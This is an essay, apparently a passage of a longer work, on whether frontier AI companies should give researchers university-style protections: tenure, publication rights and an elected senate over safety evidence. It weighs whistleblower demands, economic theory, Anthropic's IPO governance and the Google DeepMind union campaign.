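Most American academics do not have tenure and are not on track to get it. The AAUP's *Data Snapshot*, which draws on federal statistics, found that 68 per cent of faculty members held contingent appointments in the autumn of 2023, up from about 47 per cent in 1987. Contingent appointments are part-time or full-time jobs that cannot lead to tenure. Another 23 per cent of faculty members held full-time tenured posts, and the rest were on the tenure track. The figures cover teaching staff outside medicine and exclude graduate students. Even at the leading research universities, about half of the faculty held contingent appointments.

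Universities can end these academics' employment without dismissing them, by not renewing their contracts. Among part-timers, 76 per cent were on short contracts that the university had no obligation to renew. The AAUP's 2021 survey found that part-time faculty could not vote in senate elections at 66.5 per cent of institutions, although most institutions allowed at least some full-time contingent staff to vote.

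The full university model covers a minority of university teachers. An AI company that copied it would have to decide whether contractors, visiting researchers and new employees had the same rights as senior staff. Protecting only people who had proved themselves over several years would leave out some of those with the most reason to keep quiet.

### Advice without power

Many professors think even the senates are weak. *Academic Freedom as Democratization* quotes a leader of the University of California's senate on an attempt to influence the search for a new president of the university system. Professors would not join because they expected the regents, the university's governing board, to ignore them. The regents could ignore the senate partly because so few professors had spoken up. The AAUP essay calls this a catch-22 and attributes it to the chain of appointments. In many states, the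 governor appoints the board, which appoints the president, who appoints the senior administrators, and each level can overrule the one below.

The survey supports this criticism for choosing leaders and spending money, but not for courses and grades, where professors usually get their way. A senate can also embarrass a president with a vote of no confidence, but the vote does not remove anyone from office. The AAUP found that 7.4 per cent of institutions had held such a vote over three years. Recent state laws have made some public universities' senates advisory on everything.

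The essay proposes replacing shared governance with "cogovernance", in which professors would share the right to decide both general policy and particular cases. Oxford has something close to this. Its sovereign body is Congregation, an assembly of several thousand academics and other senior staff. Congregation approves changes to the university's statutes, elects members of the executive Council and must approve the appointment of the vice-chancellor, who runs the university.

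In 2006 Oxford's vice-chancellor, John Hood, proposed reforms that would have given people from outside the university much more control over Council. Congregation voted the plan down, first in a debate and then in a postal ballot, and Hood had to abandon it. An American university's senate could usually only have objected to such a plan. Yet British academics appointed since the late 1980s, including Oxford's, lack the tenure that American professors regard as the basis of academic freedom, because the Education Reform Act 1988 opened their posts to dismissal for redundancy.

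## The case for adopting the university model

Nobody seems to have proposed that an AI company adopt tenure, a right to publish and an elected senate together. In *Faculty Privilege*, a study of how American professors gained their powers, the economist Scott Masten (2024) wrote that he knew of no business that gives its researchers tenure. The case for the university model therefore has to combine arguments from people who want parts of it.

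Staff at Google came closest to asking for academic freedom by name. In December 2020 the company fired Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google described her departure as a resignation. Jeff Dean, head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research to meet the company's standard, while Gebru called the review opaque and irregular. Fortune (2020) reported that an open letter asked the managers who had rejected the paper to explain how they had reached their decision, and called on Google Research to "make an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom".

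Gebru's former team then wrote to Google's leaders that its research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests", according to Fortune (2020). After Google also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, employees asked Congress for stronger whistleblower protection for AI researchers, VentureBeat reported. *Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community* (Ebell, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2021) took the two cases as its starting point for discussing the whole field. These people wanted fair review and the freedom to criticise, and did not ask for tenure or a vote on products.

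### Why dissent could be a safety measure

The argument for such demands is that researchers who build and test a model see its dangers before anyone else does, while their leaders have reasons to discount bad news. Outsiders cannot correct the leaders because they lack the information to judge. On this view, protecting researchers who disagree makes AI safer, apart from any benefit to the researchers.

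The claims about researchers, leaders and outsiders are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven. Korbak and colleagues wrote after their dismissal from OpenAI that safety staff "see risks before anyone else", but they were defending their own work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives some independent support. It reports interviews about using AI to do AI research, which could make progress accelerate itself. All the participants from frontier companies had considered this possibility and described regular internal discussions of it. Academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

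The interviews show that company researchers pay more attention to this risk, but not that they judge it correctly. The interviews also complicate the case for copying universities. One participant said the subject was almost unmentionable in academic settings for fear of losing funding, so academic freedom had evidently not been enough to get people to discuss it.

Leaders have a motive to discount bad news, since delaying a release costs money. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, adds in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that they also have a reputation to protect. He thinks employees should not have to trust a company to handle their concerns properly by itself.

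It is less clear whether leaders act on the motive. OpenAI's executives reportedly kept quiet for weeks about the German wiki incident. But a company researcher in the 2026 interviews praised leaders for raising worries about automated research themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed Pacing the Frontier in July 2026, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. Signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished model would be.

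Researchers have a conflict of interest too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites evidence that groups behave more dishonestly when their members share a reward, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. An AI researcher's shares may well gain value if the company decides that a colleague's safety tests were good enough, whereas a chemistry professor's salary rarely depends on whether a colleague's experiment worked.

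The claim about outsiders was stronger in 2024 than it is now. OpenAI has since begun to publish reports of misaligned behaviour and has promised to admit embedded assessors. But the company still has a lot of influence over what the assessors see, and an assessor who does not know where to look may need a researcher to point out the problem.

Even if all this is true, the conclusion follows only if protection makes researchers speak up when they otherwise would not, their objections are right often enough to be worth the delay, and someone with power listens. Saunders gives another reason to protect dissent that does not depend on the dissenters being right. Employees' praise for their company means little if they are not free to criticize it publicly. Outsiders could learn something from a lack of objections if they knew that researchers could object safely.

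Supporters of the model also have to explain why researchers need formal rights when they already have so much influence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes that influence to a shortage of top researchers, a few of whom have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Greg Brockman, for example, scrapped a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to back a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Curi's sources partly credit political backlash and safety incidents, so staff pressure was probably not the only cause.

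These victories mostly concerned public policy. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argues that a few committed employees can influence how a company develops its models, but that perhaps no single employee can stop a release. AI researchers could also lose this influence, because they are working to automate AI research, and if they succeed, their employers will need them less. They may have a better chance of winning formal rights now than in a few years.

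### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

The best-known of the partial demands is the open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focused on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had announced one such structure, its Safety and Security Committee, a week earlier.

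One of the letter's four principles was that companies should not make or enforce agreements against risk-related criticism, or punish critics through their vested equity. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely accepted this, though some fear of speaking out remained after the agreements ended. A former OpenAI employee told TIME that he might lose access to equity worth millions of dollars by giving the interview, even though the company had said it did not intend to enforce his agreement.

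The signatories also wanted a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In Saunders's version, each report would go to all of them at once so that no single recipient could suppress it. The independent organisation could then tell the public that it had received several worrying reports about a company without revealing their contents. OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line and Anthropic's channel to its Responsible Scaling Officer deliver reports to the company, so they meet only part of this demand.

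Another principle was a culture of open criticism, in which employees could discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from confidential information, which a company can define to include every internal conversation. Companies seem to have moved further toward open criticism in practice than in written policy. Curi describes the rules about what researchers may post online as largely freewheeling. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the criticism. But this tolerance is only a custom, so a company can end it without breaking any promise.

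The most demanding principle would let employees publicly disclose confidential information about a risk, without retaliation, if an adequate anonymous process had failed or did not yet exist. Saunders imagines a company that promises to answer reports within 30 days and misses the deadline. The employee then goes to a journalist, sharing only as much confidential information as the story needs. OpenAI's January 2026 policy is much closer to the opposite, since it treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

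The letter had some effect on policy debate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discussed it when setting out how a state might design whistleblower protections. But a company could accept all four principles, hear every warning from its employees and still release the model.

### Proposals for a share in decisions

Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein go further in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of options for making AI companies more democratic. They point out that AI companies routinely give employees shares but no formal way to influence decisions. One remedy would be worker-run committees with a say over matters that management usually decides alone. Another is codetermination, the German system in which workers' representatives sit on company boards. A company could also give employees' shares extra votes, as the biotechnology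 firm Ginkgo Bioworks did when it went public in 2021 with a class of employee stock carrying ten times the usual voting rights.

Under the proposal, employees would share this power with others. A rotating council of experts and ordinary citizens could advise the company, make binding decisions or hold a seat on its board. "Evaluation juries" of specialists would score how serious a model's test results were when it was unclear which social effects were acceptable. To protect the company's mission from its investors, a trust could own the company, or an outside organisation could hold a "golden share" with the right to stop specific violations.

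The case for a faculty senate rests mostly on expertise, but these proposals have a different rationale. Schneider et al. want to hear from as many kinds of worker as possible, from elite engineers to support staff, because they think a powerful company should answer to more people. They also warn that employees may lack the information to decide well and cannot necessarily be relied on to serve the public when a small elite stands to make a lot of money. That warning applies even more strongly to a body made up only of researchers.

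Some companies have already given review bodies real power over narrow questions. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* cites Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Microsoft's equivalent committee only advises. Researchers do not elect these bodies, but the examples show that a technology company can let a committee decide something important without giving it control of the whole business.

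US government agencies offer another precedent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers how a government-led project to build AGI (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) should handle dissent among its technical staff. It draws on the formal dissent channels at the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy. Some dissent channels mainly inform leaders of a disagreement and place little obligation on them to respond. The paper recommends a more involved process that tries to settle the dispute. It also reports that fear of retaliation has often stopped government employees from using the channels, even though most agencies forbid retaliation. A right to be heard may therefore do little for researchers if they can still lose their jobs for using it.

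### Why universities share power

Masten (2006), in *Authority and Commitment*, offers a reason for owners to give up power. He looked at who controlled 31 kinds of decision at 826 American colleges and universities and found more democracy at large research universities than at small liberal arts colleges. This runs against the conventional view that democratic decision-making works badly in large, varied organisations because more people disagree about more things. Masten favours the explanation that shared authority makes promises believable. A professor has little reason to rely on the word of a president who can change any rule at will. If changes need the faculty's agreement, the president finds it harder to go back on a deal.

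*Democracy and Credible Commitment in Universities* (Foss, 2010) summarised the theory for a general audience. Masten added a comment comparing it to the ideas of Montesquieu and James Madison, who valued democracy as a way to restrain arbitrary rulers and protect individual rights. On this view, a senate is useful even if it is slow and its members disagree, because its main job is to stop the president from breaking promises.

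In *Faculty Privilege*, Masten explained which promises universities find hard to make. Suppose a university asks a chemist to run a department for five years in return for better pay later. In Masten's model, professors divide their time between research and other duties, and what other universities will pay for a professor's research depends on the "academic capital" built up through research. Running the department leaves the chemist less time for research, so their academic capital falls behind. By the time the reward is due, the chemist has worse offers from elsewhere and the university can safely break its promise. A chemist who foresees this will refuse the job, even though the original bargain would have suited both sides.

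A guarantee of employment helps only if the university cannot decide for itself what counts as bad performance. Masten therefore thinks tenure was effective because professors had power over appointments and dismissals. Earlier systems that left these decisions to presidents and boards differed little from employment at will. He cites a historian who counted 68 dismissals of professors with indefinite appointments between 1860 and 1914, 62 of them without a hearing.

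Masten's evidence that this arrangement improves research is mixed. For 1970, he estimated that giving professors power over personnel had raised research output at the universities that did so, but would have lowered it at the others. For 2001, he found no causal effect, although universities where professors had this power still published more. If the theory is right, the benefits depend a lot on the institution.

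Frontier developers with a public mission have a problem like the one Masten describes. They promise to hold back a dangerous model, which is easy to promise but hard to do once the model is finished and a rival is about to release its own. Executives who also judge the safety evidence can appear to keep the promise by accepting weaker evidence. This would be harder to do quietly if someone else had to agree that the evidence was good enough.

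Some researchers are also in a position like the chemist's. A researcher who spends years on confidential safety tests may be unable to publish them, and so builds less of the reputation that would lead to a job elsewhere. That researcher relies on the company's promise to take the results seriously.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. According to Foss, democratic governance is more advantageous when professors find it hard to change employers, but the best AI researchers can do so easily. In Masten's theory, universities make promises to professors, who can use their authority to enforce them. A developer promises the public that it will be careful, and researchers who own shares might not mind if it breaks that promise. Masten also found that universities affiliated with a state or a church tend to be governed more like firms. These universities too serve a purpose beyond profit,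 so a public mission is evidently not enough to make an institution share power with its experts.

Sharing power doesn't make a promise unbreakable either. University boards can rewrite their bylaws, as Masten acknowledges, so the arrangement lasts only if keeping it suits them better than ending it. For an AI company, the best reason to keep it would probably be recruitment. The economists David Cutler and Edward Glaeser argue in a 2026 working paper, whose abstract the newsletter profmadison reprinted, that autonomy attracts intellectuals to universities and has helped the institutions adapt for almost a thousand years. An OpenAI investor similarly told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first to keep their top researchers.

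### A three-part charter

The AI company charter below combines the partial demands with the university rules. It is a reconstruction, and none of the people discussed above has endorsed it as a whole.

| Part of the charter | University original |
| --- | --- |
| (a) The company may dismiss a researcher only for adequate cause, which it must prove at a hearing before elected peers. | The AAUP's 1940 rule on adequate cause and the hearing procedure in its recommended regulations |
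| (b) Researchers may publish their work unless the company refuses in writing, with reasons. They can appeal against a refusal. | The freedom to publish in the AAUP's 1940 statement, with a duty to give reasons borrowed from the 1966 statement |
| (c) An elected research senate has authority over named matters, such as evaluation standards and the adequacy of safety evidence. Leaders may overrule it only rarely and with detailed written reasons. | The faculty's primary responsibility for courses and degrees in the 1966 statement, subject to reasoned override |

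Under part (a), a company could still dismiss a researcher for adequate cause, such as inventing results or selling trade secrets. But it would have to prove the charge to other researchers, and could not dismiss a critic just by calling them a poor performer. The company would also have to choose a probationary period. The AAUP allows up to seven years, but in such a young industry, a company that used all seven would protect very few people, and Anthropic, which began in 2021, would not yet protect any researchers.

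Part (b) differs most from the university model. Professors do not need their employer's permission to publish. An AI company could not offer that freedom, because some results would help competitors or criminals. The charter would keep publication review but require the company to explain what harm a paper would do. Gebru's supporters had to ask for such an explanation afterward.

The senate in part (c) would judge evidence roughly as professors judge students. It would set the standard for a safety test and decide whether a model's results met it. Executives would still choose the price, the customers and the release date.

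Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and concludes that it could not. An evaluator thinks the testers gave up too early. Her manager disagrees, so she takes the matter to the senate, where a committee with access to the results finds the evidence inadequate. The chief executive wants to release the model anyway because a rival has already released one with similar abilities, but must first put that reason in writing and give the senate a chance to answer it. The senate might reply that nobody has tested the rival's model properly either. The evaluator's manager cannot fire her for causing the delay, and she can ask to publish her improved test, though the company might well refuse on the grounds that it would teach people how to get dangerous help from a model. The chief executive may still release the model, but the board will have both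 the senate's objection and the reasons for overruling it.

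## The case for keeping decisions with company leaders

The charter would let elected researchers delay a product that has cost billions of dollars to build. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, put Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion when it went public in November 2026, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September. A company with these commitments has to sell its models while they are still among the best, whereas a biology department can debate a statistics course for a year without losing its students to a rival.

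Economists worked out much of the case for managerial control long before frontier AI developers existed. They wrote about drug research, farm cooperatives and law firms, so their arguments need some adapting.

### When freedom pays and when direction does

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) asked when a line of research should move from a university to a company. In their model, university scientists choose their own projects and methods, while a company's owner chooses for its scientists. Scientists like to choose, so the company has to pay them more, but it can assign all of them to the work most likely to lead to a product.

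Their example is a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten successful stages of research. At the last stage, salaries are tiny compared with the drug's value, and the owner wants every scientist working on the task. At the first stage, even a success may leave only one chance in a thousand of completing the other nine, so that success is worth about $10 million. If a company scientist costs $200,000 a year and a university scientist $100,000, it may be better to hire university scientists and accept that some of them will choose to work on other problems.

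To derive the general condition, suppose one scientist works on one stage. If the scientist pursues the useful project, the stage succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth *V*. A scientist who is free to choose pursues the useful project with probability *α*, and otherwise does something more enjoyable that does not advance the product. The free scientist earns *w*, and one told what to work on earns *w* plus a premium *m* for giving up control.

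| | Scientist chooses | Company directs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the stage succeeds | *αp* | *p* |
| Pay | *w* | *w + m* |
| Expected gain | *αpV − w* | *pV − w − m* |

Direction gives the larger gain when *V* is greater than *m*/(*p*(1 − *α*)). If *p* = 0.5, *α* = 0.6 and the premium *m* is $1 million, the free scientist has a 30 per cent chance of success and the directed one has a 50 per cent chance. The extra 20 percentage points are worth the extra $1 million only if success is worth more than $5 million.

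Aghion and colleagues also explain where the premium comes from. They write *z* for how much a scientist dislikes doing the less attractive project, measured in money. A directed scientist expects to face that project with probability 1 − *α*, so the premium is (1 − *α*)*z*. Substituting this for *m* in the condition cancels the 1 − *α*, so direction pays whenever *V* is greater than *z*/*p*. In the example, *z* is $2.5 million and the threshold is still $5 million.

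Whether a company should direct its scientists depends mostly on the value of success, which rises with every completed stage. A project should therefore start with freedom, switch to direction later, and never return to freedom. How often scientists would choose the useful project by themselves does not matter. If they nearly always would, direction gains the company little, but it also has little downside, because they will rarely have to do work they dislike.

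A frontier model that is ready for release is at the last stage of development. Researchers may accept lower salaries in exchange for freedom to choose their work, but if the model will earn billions, the company would be foolish to give them that freedom to save on pay.

### Which side safety research falls on

Some safety research is far from any product. Nobody knows which approach will explain why AI models acquire the aims they do, and a manager who chooses one approach for everybody may well choose the wrong one. In an extension of their model, Aghion and colleagues suppose that a scientist who strays from the planned research sometimes finds an idea that starts new lines of research. A company ignores these lines because they are too far from a commercial payoff to justify the wages it pays. This favours leaving scientists free for longer.

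A company can also take over too early. In a numerical example with eight stages, the product had a 7.8 per cent chance of success if the first three stages took place in a university, but 4.4 per cent if a company took over after the first. The company hired too few scientists because it paid higher wages. The example favours the university by assuming that its scientists cost nothing, but the same effect can arise with less extreme numbers.

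Testing a finished AI system is late-stage work, so the model supports letting company leaders tell evaluators which dangers to test for and when to finish. It does not support letting leaders tell evaluators what to conclude, because it assumes that everyone can see whether a stage has succeeded, and people in a dispute over release disagree about exactly that. The evaluator who wanted a longer biological weapons test was questioning whether the testing was sufficient, not asking for more enjoyable work.

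In the basic model, the owner also always knows which project is useful. Aghion and colleagues drop this assumption in another extension, where the owner has to spend effort to find out and otherwise leaves the scientists alone. The owner gains more from being informed as a project nears completion, so companies become more controlling in the late stages, though they may exert little control before then. 3M and Google reportedly let some employees spend a day a week on their own research, but a company can cancel such an arrangement at any time.

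For AI, the model's most serious omission is harm to outsiders. In the model, finishing the product never makes anyone worse off. Suppose instead that a release is worth $10 billion to the company but has a 1 per cent chance of doing $2 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $20 billion, so society would be better off without the release. The company still considers only the large value of the last stage to itself, so it directs everybody towards finishing and efficiently reaches the wrong result.

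The argument for letting leaders direct people's work therefore depends on how good the leaders' goal is. It doesn't follow that researchers should decide instead, because they own shares too, and someone outside the company, such as a regulator, might be better placed to make it take account of the damage.

### What scientists give up for freedom

The model depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. The main evidence is the economist Scott Stern's 2004 study, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, which compared different job offers to the same person. Comparing different people's salaries would be misleading, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

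Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral position. Williams's MIT lecture slides, *Scientific workforce* (2015), give the main sample as 164 job offers to 66 people. Across the whole sample, jobs that allowed more science appeared to pay more. Among offers to the same person, such jobs paid less, even when Stern left out academic jobs. Aghion and colleagues put the difference at roughly 20 to 30 per cent of salary. They thought this might understate the value of freedom, because scientists who would never consider a company job do not appear in the data.

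The result for non-academic jobs suggests that a company can save money by offering its scientists some academic freedom, which makes parts of the university model look more practical. But it also suggests that freedom is a benefit like any other, so a company that pays enough, as frontier AI developers can afford to, can withhold it.

*The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that they differed a lot in how much extra pay they would require to give up publishing. Some would require none. Abler scientists wanted more, as did those who cared about advancing knowledge and not just about their next job. A company that restricts publication may therefore lose the people it most wants to judge its safety evidence. However, neither survey covered AI researchers or measured what scientists would pay for the freedom to criticise their employer. A researcher could be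 willing to stop publishing but unwilling to keep quiet about a dangerous model.

### The cost of deciding together

Researchers know more about a model than its investors do, but the legal scholar Henry Hansmann doubts that such knowledge is enough reason to give employees control. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) observes that dispersed shareholders often own large firms and employees rarely do, even though employees should be much better at monitoring managers.

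A firm's investors, workers, customers or suppliers could own it. Hansmann argued that ownership tends to go to the group that makes the total cost lowest, counting both the group's cost of owning the firm and the firm's cost of contracting with everyone else. One cost of ownership is reaching decisions together. Owners need time to learn about an issue, discuss it and form coalitions. They may then decide badly, because a majority can outvote a minority that cares much more, or because a well-informed faction controls the agenda. Both problems grow as the owners' interests diverge.

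His evidence is mostly the kinds of firms that exist. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though handling several would spread their risks. Employee-owned firms usually belong to people who do very similar jobs, such as the senior lawyers in a law firm. Leading law firms once commonly divided their profits strictly by the partners' age, which gave nobody a financial reason to work harder but apparently prevented quarrels. Hansmann had earlier concluded in *Employee Ownership Of Firms* (1998) that other forms of ownership typically have the advantage when the employees in control do not have very similar interests, as is usually the case.

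AI researchers have different interests. Some make models more capable, and others look for reasons not to release them. A researcher who joined early may own very valuable shares and have much more to lose from a delay than a new colleague. A research senate could fight over who gets computing power, or over the political causes that have already divided OpenAI's staff and executives.

However, the charter's senate would own nothing and would decide only named matters. Researchers who disagree about the company's future can often agree that a test was badly designed, so Hansmann's objection is much weaker for a narrow technical question than for control of a whole business. It still applies in part, because whether evidence is good enough depends partly on how much risk a person will accept, and researchers differ most on that.

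Masten's finding that large research universities are more democratic than small colleges also seems hard to reconcile with Hansmann's argument, since people in a large university presumably have more varied interests. Hansmann could answer that universities are poor evidence. He pointed out that a nonprofit can survive indefinitely without earning any return on its capital, and that its managers gain nothing from selling it to someone who would run it better. An inefficient company is more likely to fail or be bought. On this view, universities' survival for centuries is little evidence that their governance is efficient.

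His explanation of why nonprofits exist is more helpful to critics of AI companies. Donors to famine relief cannot see how much food their money bought, so a firm with owners would be tempted to deliver less. A firm that cannot distribute its profits has less reason to cheat. The public also cannot see how carefully a company has tested its model. This is a reason not to let people who profit from a release judge whether it is safe, including both executives and researchers with shares. A panel with no financial stake would fit the argument better than either group.

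### Who answers for the decision

Leaders can also point out that Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, makes the board responsible for managing a company unless its charter provides otherwise. Directors must inform themselves properly and act loyally, and shareholders can sue them if they do not. Members of a research senate would not ordinarily owe the same duties. If a disastrous release followed a senate's advice, the directors would still be accountable for it, so it seems reasonable for them to decide.

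Anthropic's directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which it proposed to sell shares to the public, explains that a public benefit corporation must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore turn down a profitable release because it was too dangerous. A defender of the present arrangement might add that a senate is unnecessary if the board already has to consider the public.

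But a duty to balance interests gives the board wide discretion, and only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Directors would remain legally responsible under the charter, because they could still overrule its senate. The senate would also leave a written record of warnings from the company's own experts, which would be very useful to anyone suing the company after an accident. Company lawyers would probably see this as a strong reason not to have a senate, but it would also give directors a reason to read the warnings carefully.

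Anthropic's IPO shows how far a company can depart from ordinary shareholder control. The table combines information from the filing and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Zinner and Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Share class | Holder | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors |
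| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the other four directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |

The filing warned Class A shareholders that their votes would generally make no difference. Investors nevertheless put in nearly $120 billion, including a private sale held alongside the public one. This makes it hard to argue that a frontier developer must give investors control to raise money. Investors may still want to know who is in control, which is fairly clear at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the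 employees they can overrule the Trust.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on at least one important matter, but they can use it to help the founders against the Trust rather than to check the company's leaders, which is its purpose under the charter.

The founders also planned for deadlock. If a majority of them cannot agree how to vote their share, Lichtenberg explained, it is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. A company with a research senate would need a similar rule, such as a deadline after which the chief executive may treat the senate's silence as consent. Otherwise, a faction could stop a release by prolonging the debate.

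The best practical reason for having a single decision-maker is speed. If a released model starts attacking other companies' computers, someone has to be able to withdraw it within hours, and everybody needs to know who that is. Members of a large group can also blame each other if their decision goes wrong. These are good reasons to let the chief executive stop a model without asking anybody, but weaker reasons to let the chief executive release one alone, because a release can usually wait a few days for a second opinion. The main risk of waiting is that a rival may release first.

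Universities already divide authority over some dangerous and expensive operations. MIT runs a nuclear reactor on its campus, and the University of California, with a budget of more than $50 billion a year, runs several large medical centres. Neither university has its professors vote on how to run a reactor or an emergency ward. Licensed operators run a university reactor and can shut it down, while a separate committee reviews its safety. In a teaching hospital, committees of doctors assess whether a colleague is fit to practise, and managers handle the money and the buildings.

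Authority can be divided in dangerous work, such as running reactors and hospitals, if each group has a definite job. This supports having a body of experts judge safety evidence, but it gives much less support to a senate that shares in commercial decisions, since professors have little say over money even in universities. The people who run reactors and hospitals are also under less pressure to hurry than the leaders of a company whose competitors may release a better model next month.

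### What a stock market listing does to staff speech

Selling shares also restricts what a company and its staff may say. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a planned share offering. It gave no price or number of shares and stated that the notice was not an offer to sell any. Anthropic published the notice under Rule 135 of the Securities Act, which lets a company announce a planned offering if it includes only a short list of facts. While an offering is under way, a researcher's public praise for the company's next model can worry its lawyers, because regulators might treat the remark as an attempt to sell shares outside the official prospectus.

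After the listing, employees may not trade on important information that the public lacks, or pass it to someone who will. The company and its senior officials may not give it to selected investors either. News that a new model had failed a safety test could easily move the share price. Members of a research senate would often learn such news early, so they would have to stop trading until it was public, and might be unable to explain their votes before then. Leaders can reasonably say that every additional person who knows makes a leak more likely, in addition to the risk of spreading dangerous technical details.

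These rules mainly cover selling, trading and selective disclosure, and leave considerable room for opinions about the dangers of AI. Days after the confidential filing, Anthropic itself suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that one of his colleagues then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent. The flotation went ahead two months later.

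A stock market listing can even make internal disagreement more useful to the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic disclosed possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" to investors in its October filing. The website The State of AI pointed out that a company is legally liable for such statements, unlike the warnings in its blog posts. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger quite a lot in the filing. A company's directors need to find out before investors do if many of its researchers believe the risks are worse than its prospectus suggests.

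A research senate could probably operate within these rules if its members accepted the same trading restrictions as directors and the company released important findings to everybody at once. Members would have to be more careful than professors are about what they told colleagues and when.

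## The case for unions, whistleblower law and outside assessors

An AI company that creates a research senate can also abolish it, and is most likely to want to when the senate objects to something expensive. People who take this problem seriously tend to have more trust in checks the company does not control, such as a union, a statute or an outside organisation that can publish its findings.

Google's history supports the case for unions, whistleblower law and outside assessors, because its employees won a dispute in 2018 without gaining any rights they could use in the next one. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google did not renew the contract. According to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*, Google has since scrapped its pledge not to build AI for weapons and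 signed a larger, classified agreement with the Pentagon.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London began organising in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped the weapons pledge. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, says the staff object in particular to agreements with the US and Israeli militaries.

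In May 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. The Next Web reported that 98 per cent of DeepMind's UK workers had voted to unionise, but Fortune (2026) reported that no vote had taken place among employees in general. Google declined on 20 May. It offered talks through a public mediation body instead, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

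John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED that managers had treated the meetings that followed as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides of the question.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would be binding on Google. WIRED reported that roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles were covered. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives 1,200, apparently counting the whole London office. On 1 December she said the vote was coming soon. The unions will win if more people vote yes than no.

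The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that would let armies automate killing. They also want Google to end its military contracts and create an independent ethics body. Employees told Steinhorn that Google argues they may legally negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts they work on.

British law gives Google a fairly strong case. When the committee orders recognition, an employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but it has to bargain over other subjects only if both sides agree to include them. So the unions could win the ballot and still have no legal right to bargain over who uses DeepMind's models.

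They would have to rely on bargaining power, which DeepMind's researchers have. Steinhorn says the company worries about losing staff and has had no layoffs in years. A union can also call a strike, but in Britain a lawful strike has to be mainly about matters such as the terms of employment. A demand for a right to refuse certain work probably meets that test, but a demand to cancel a contract with an army may not.

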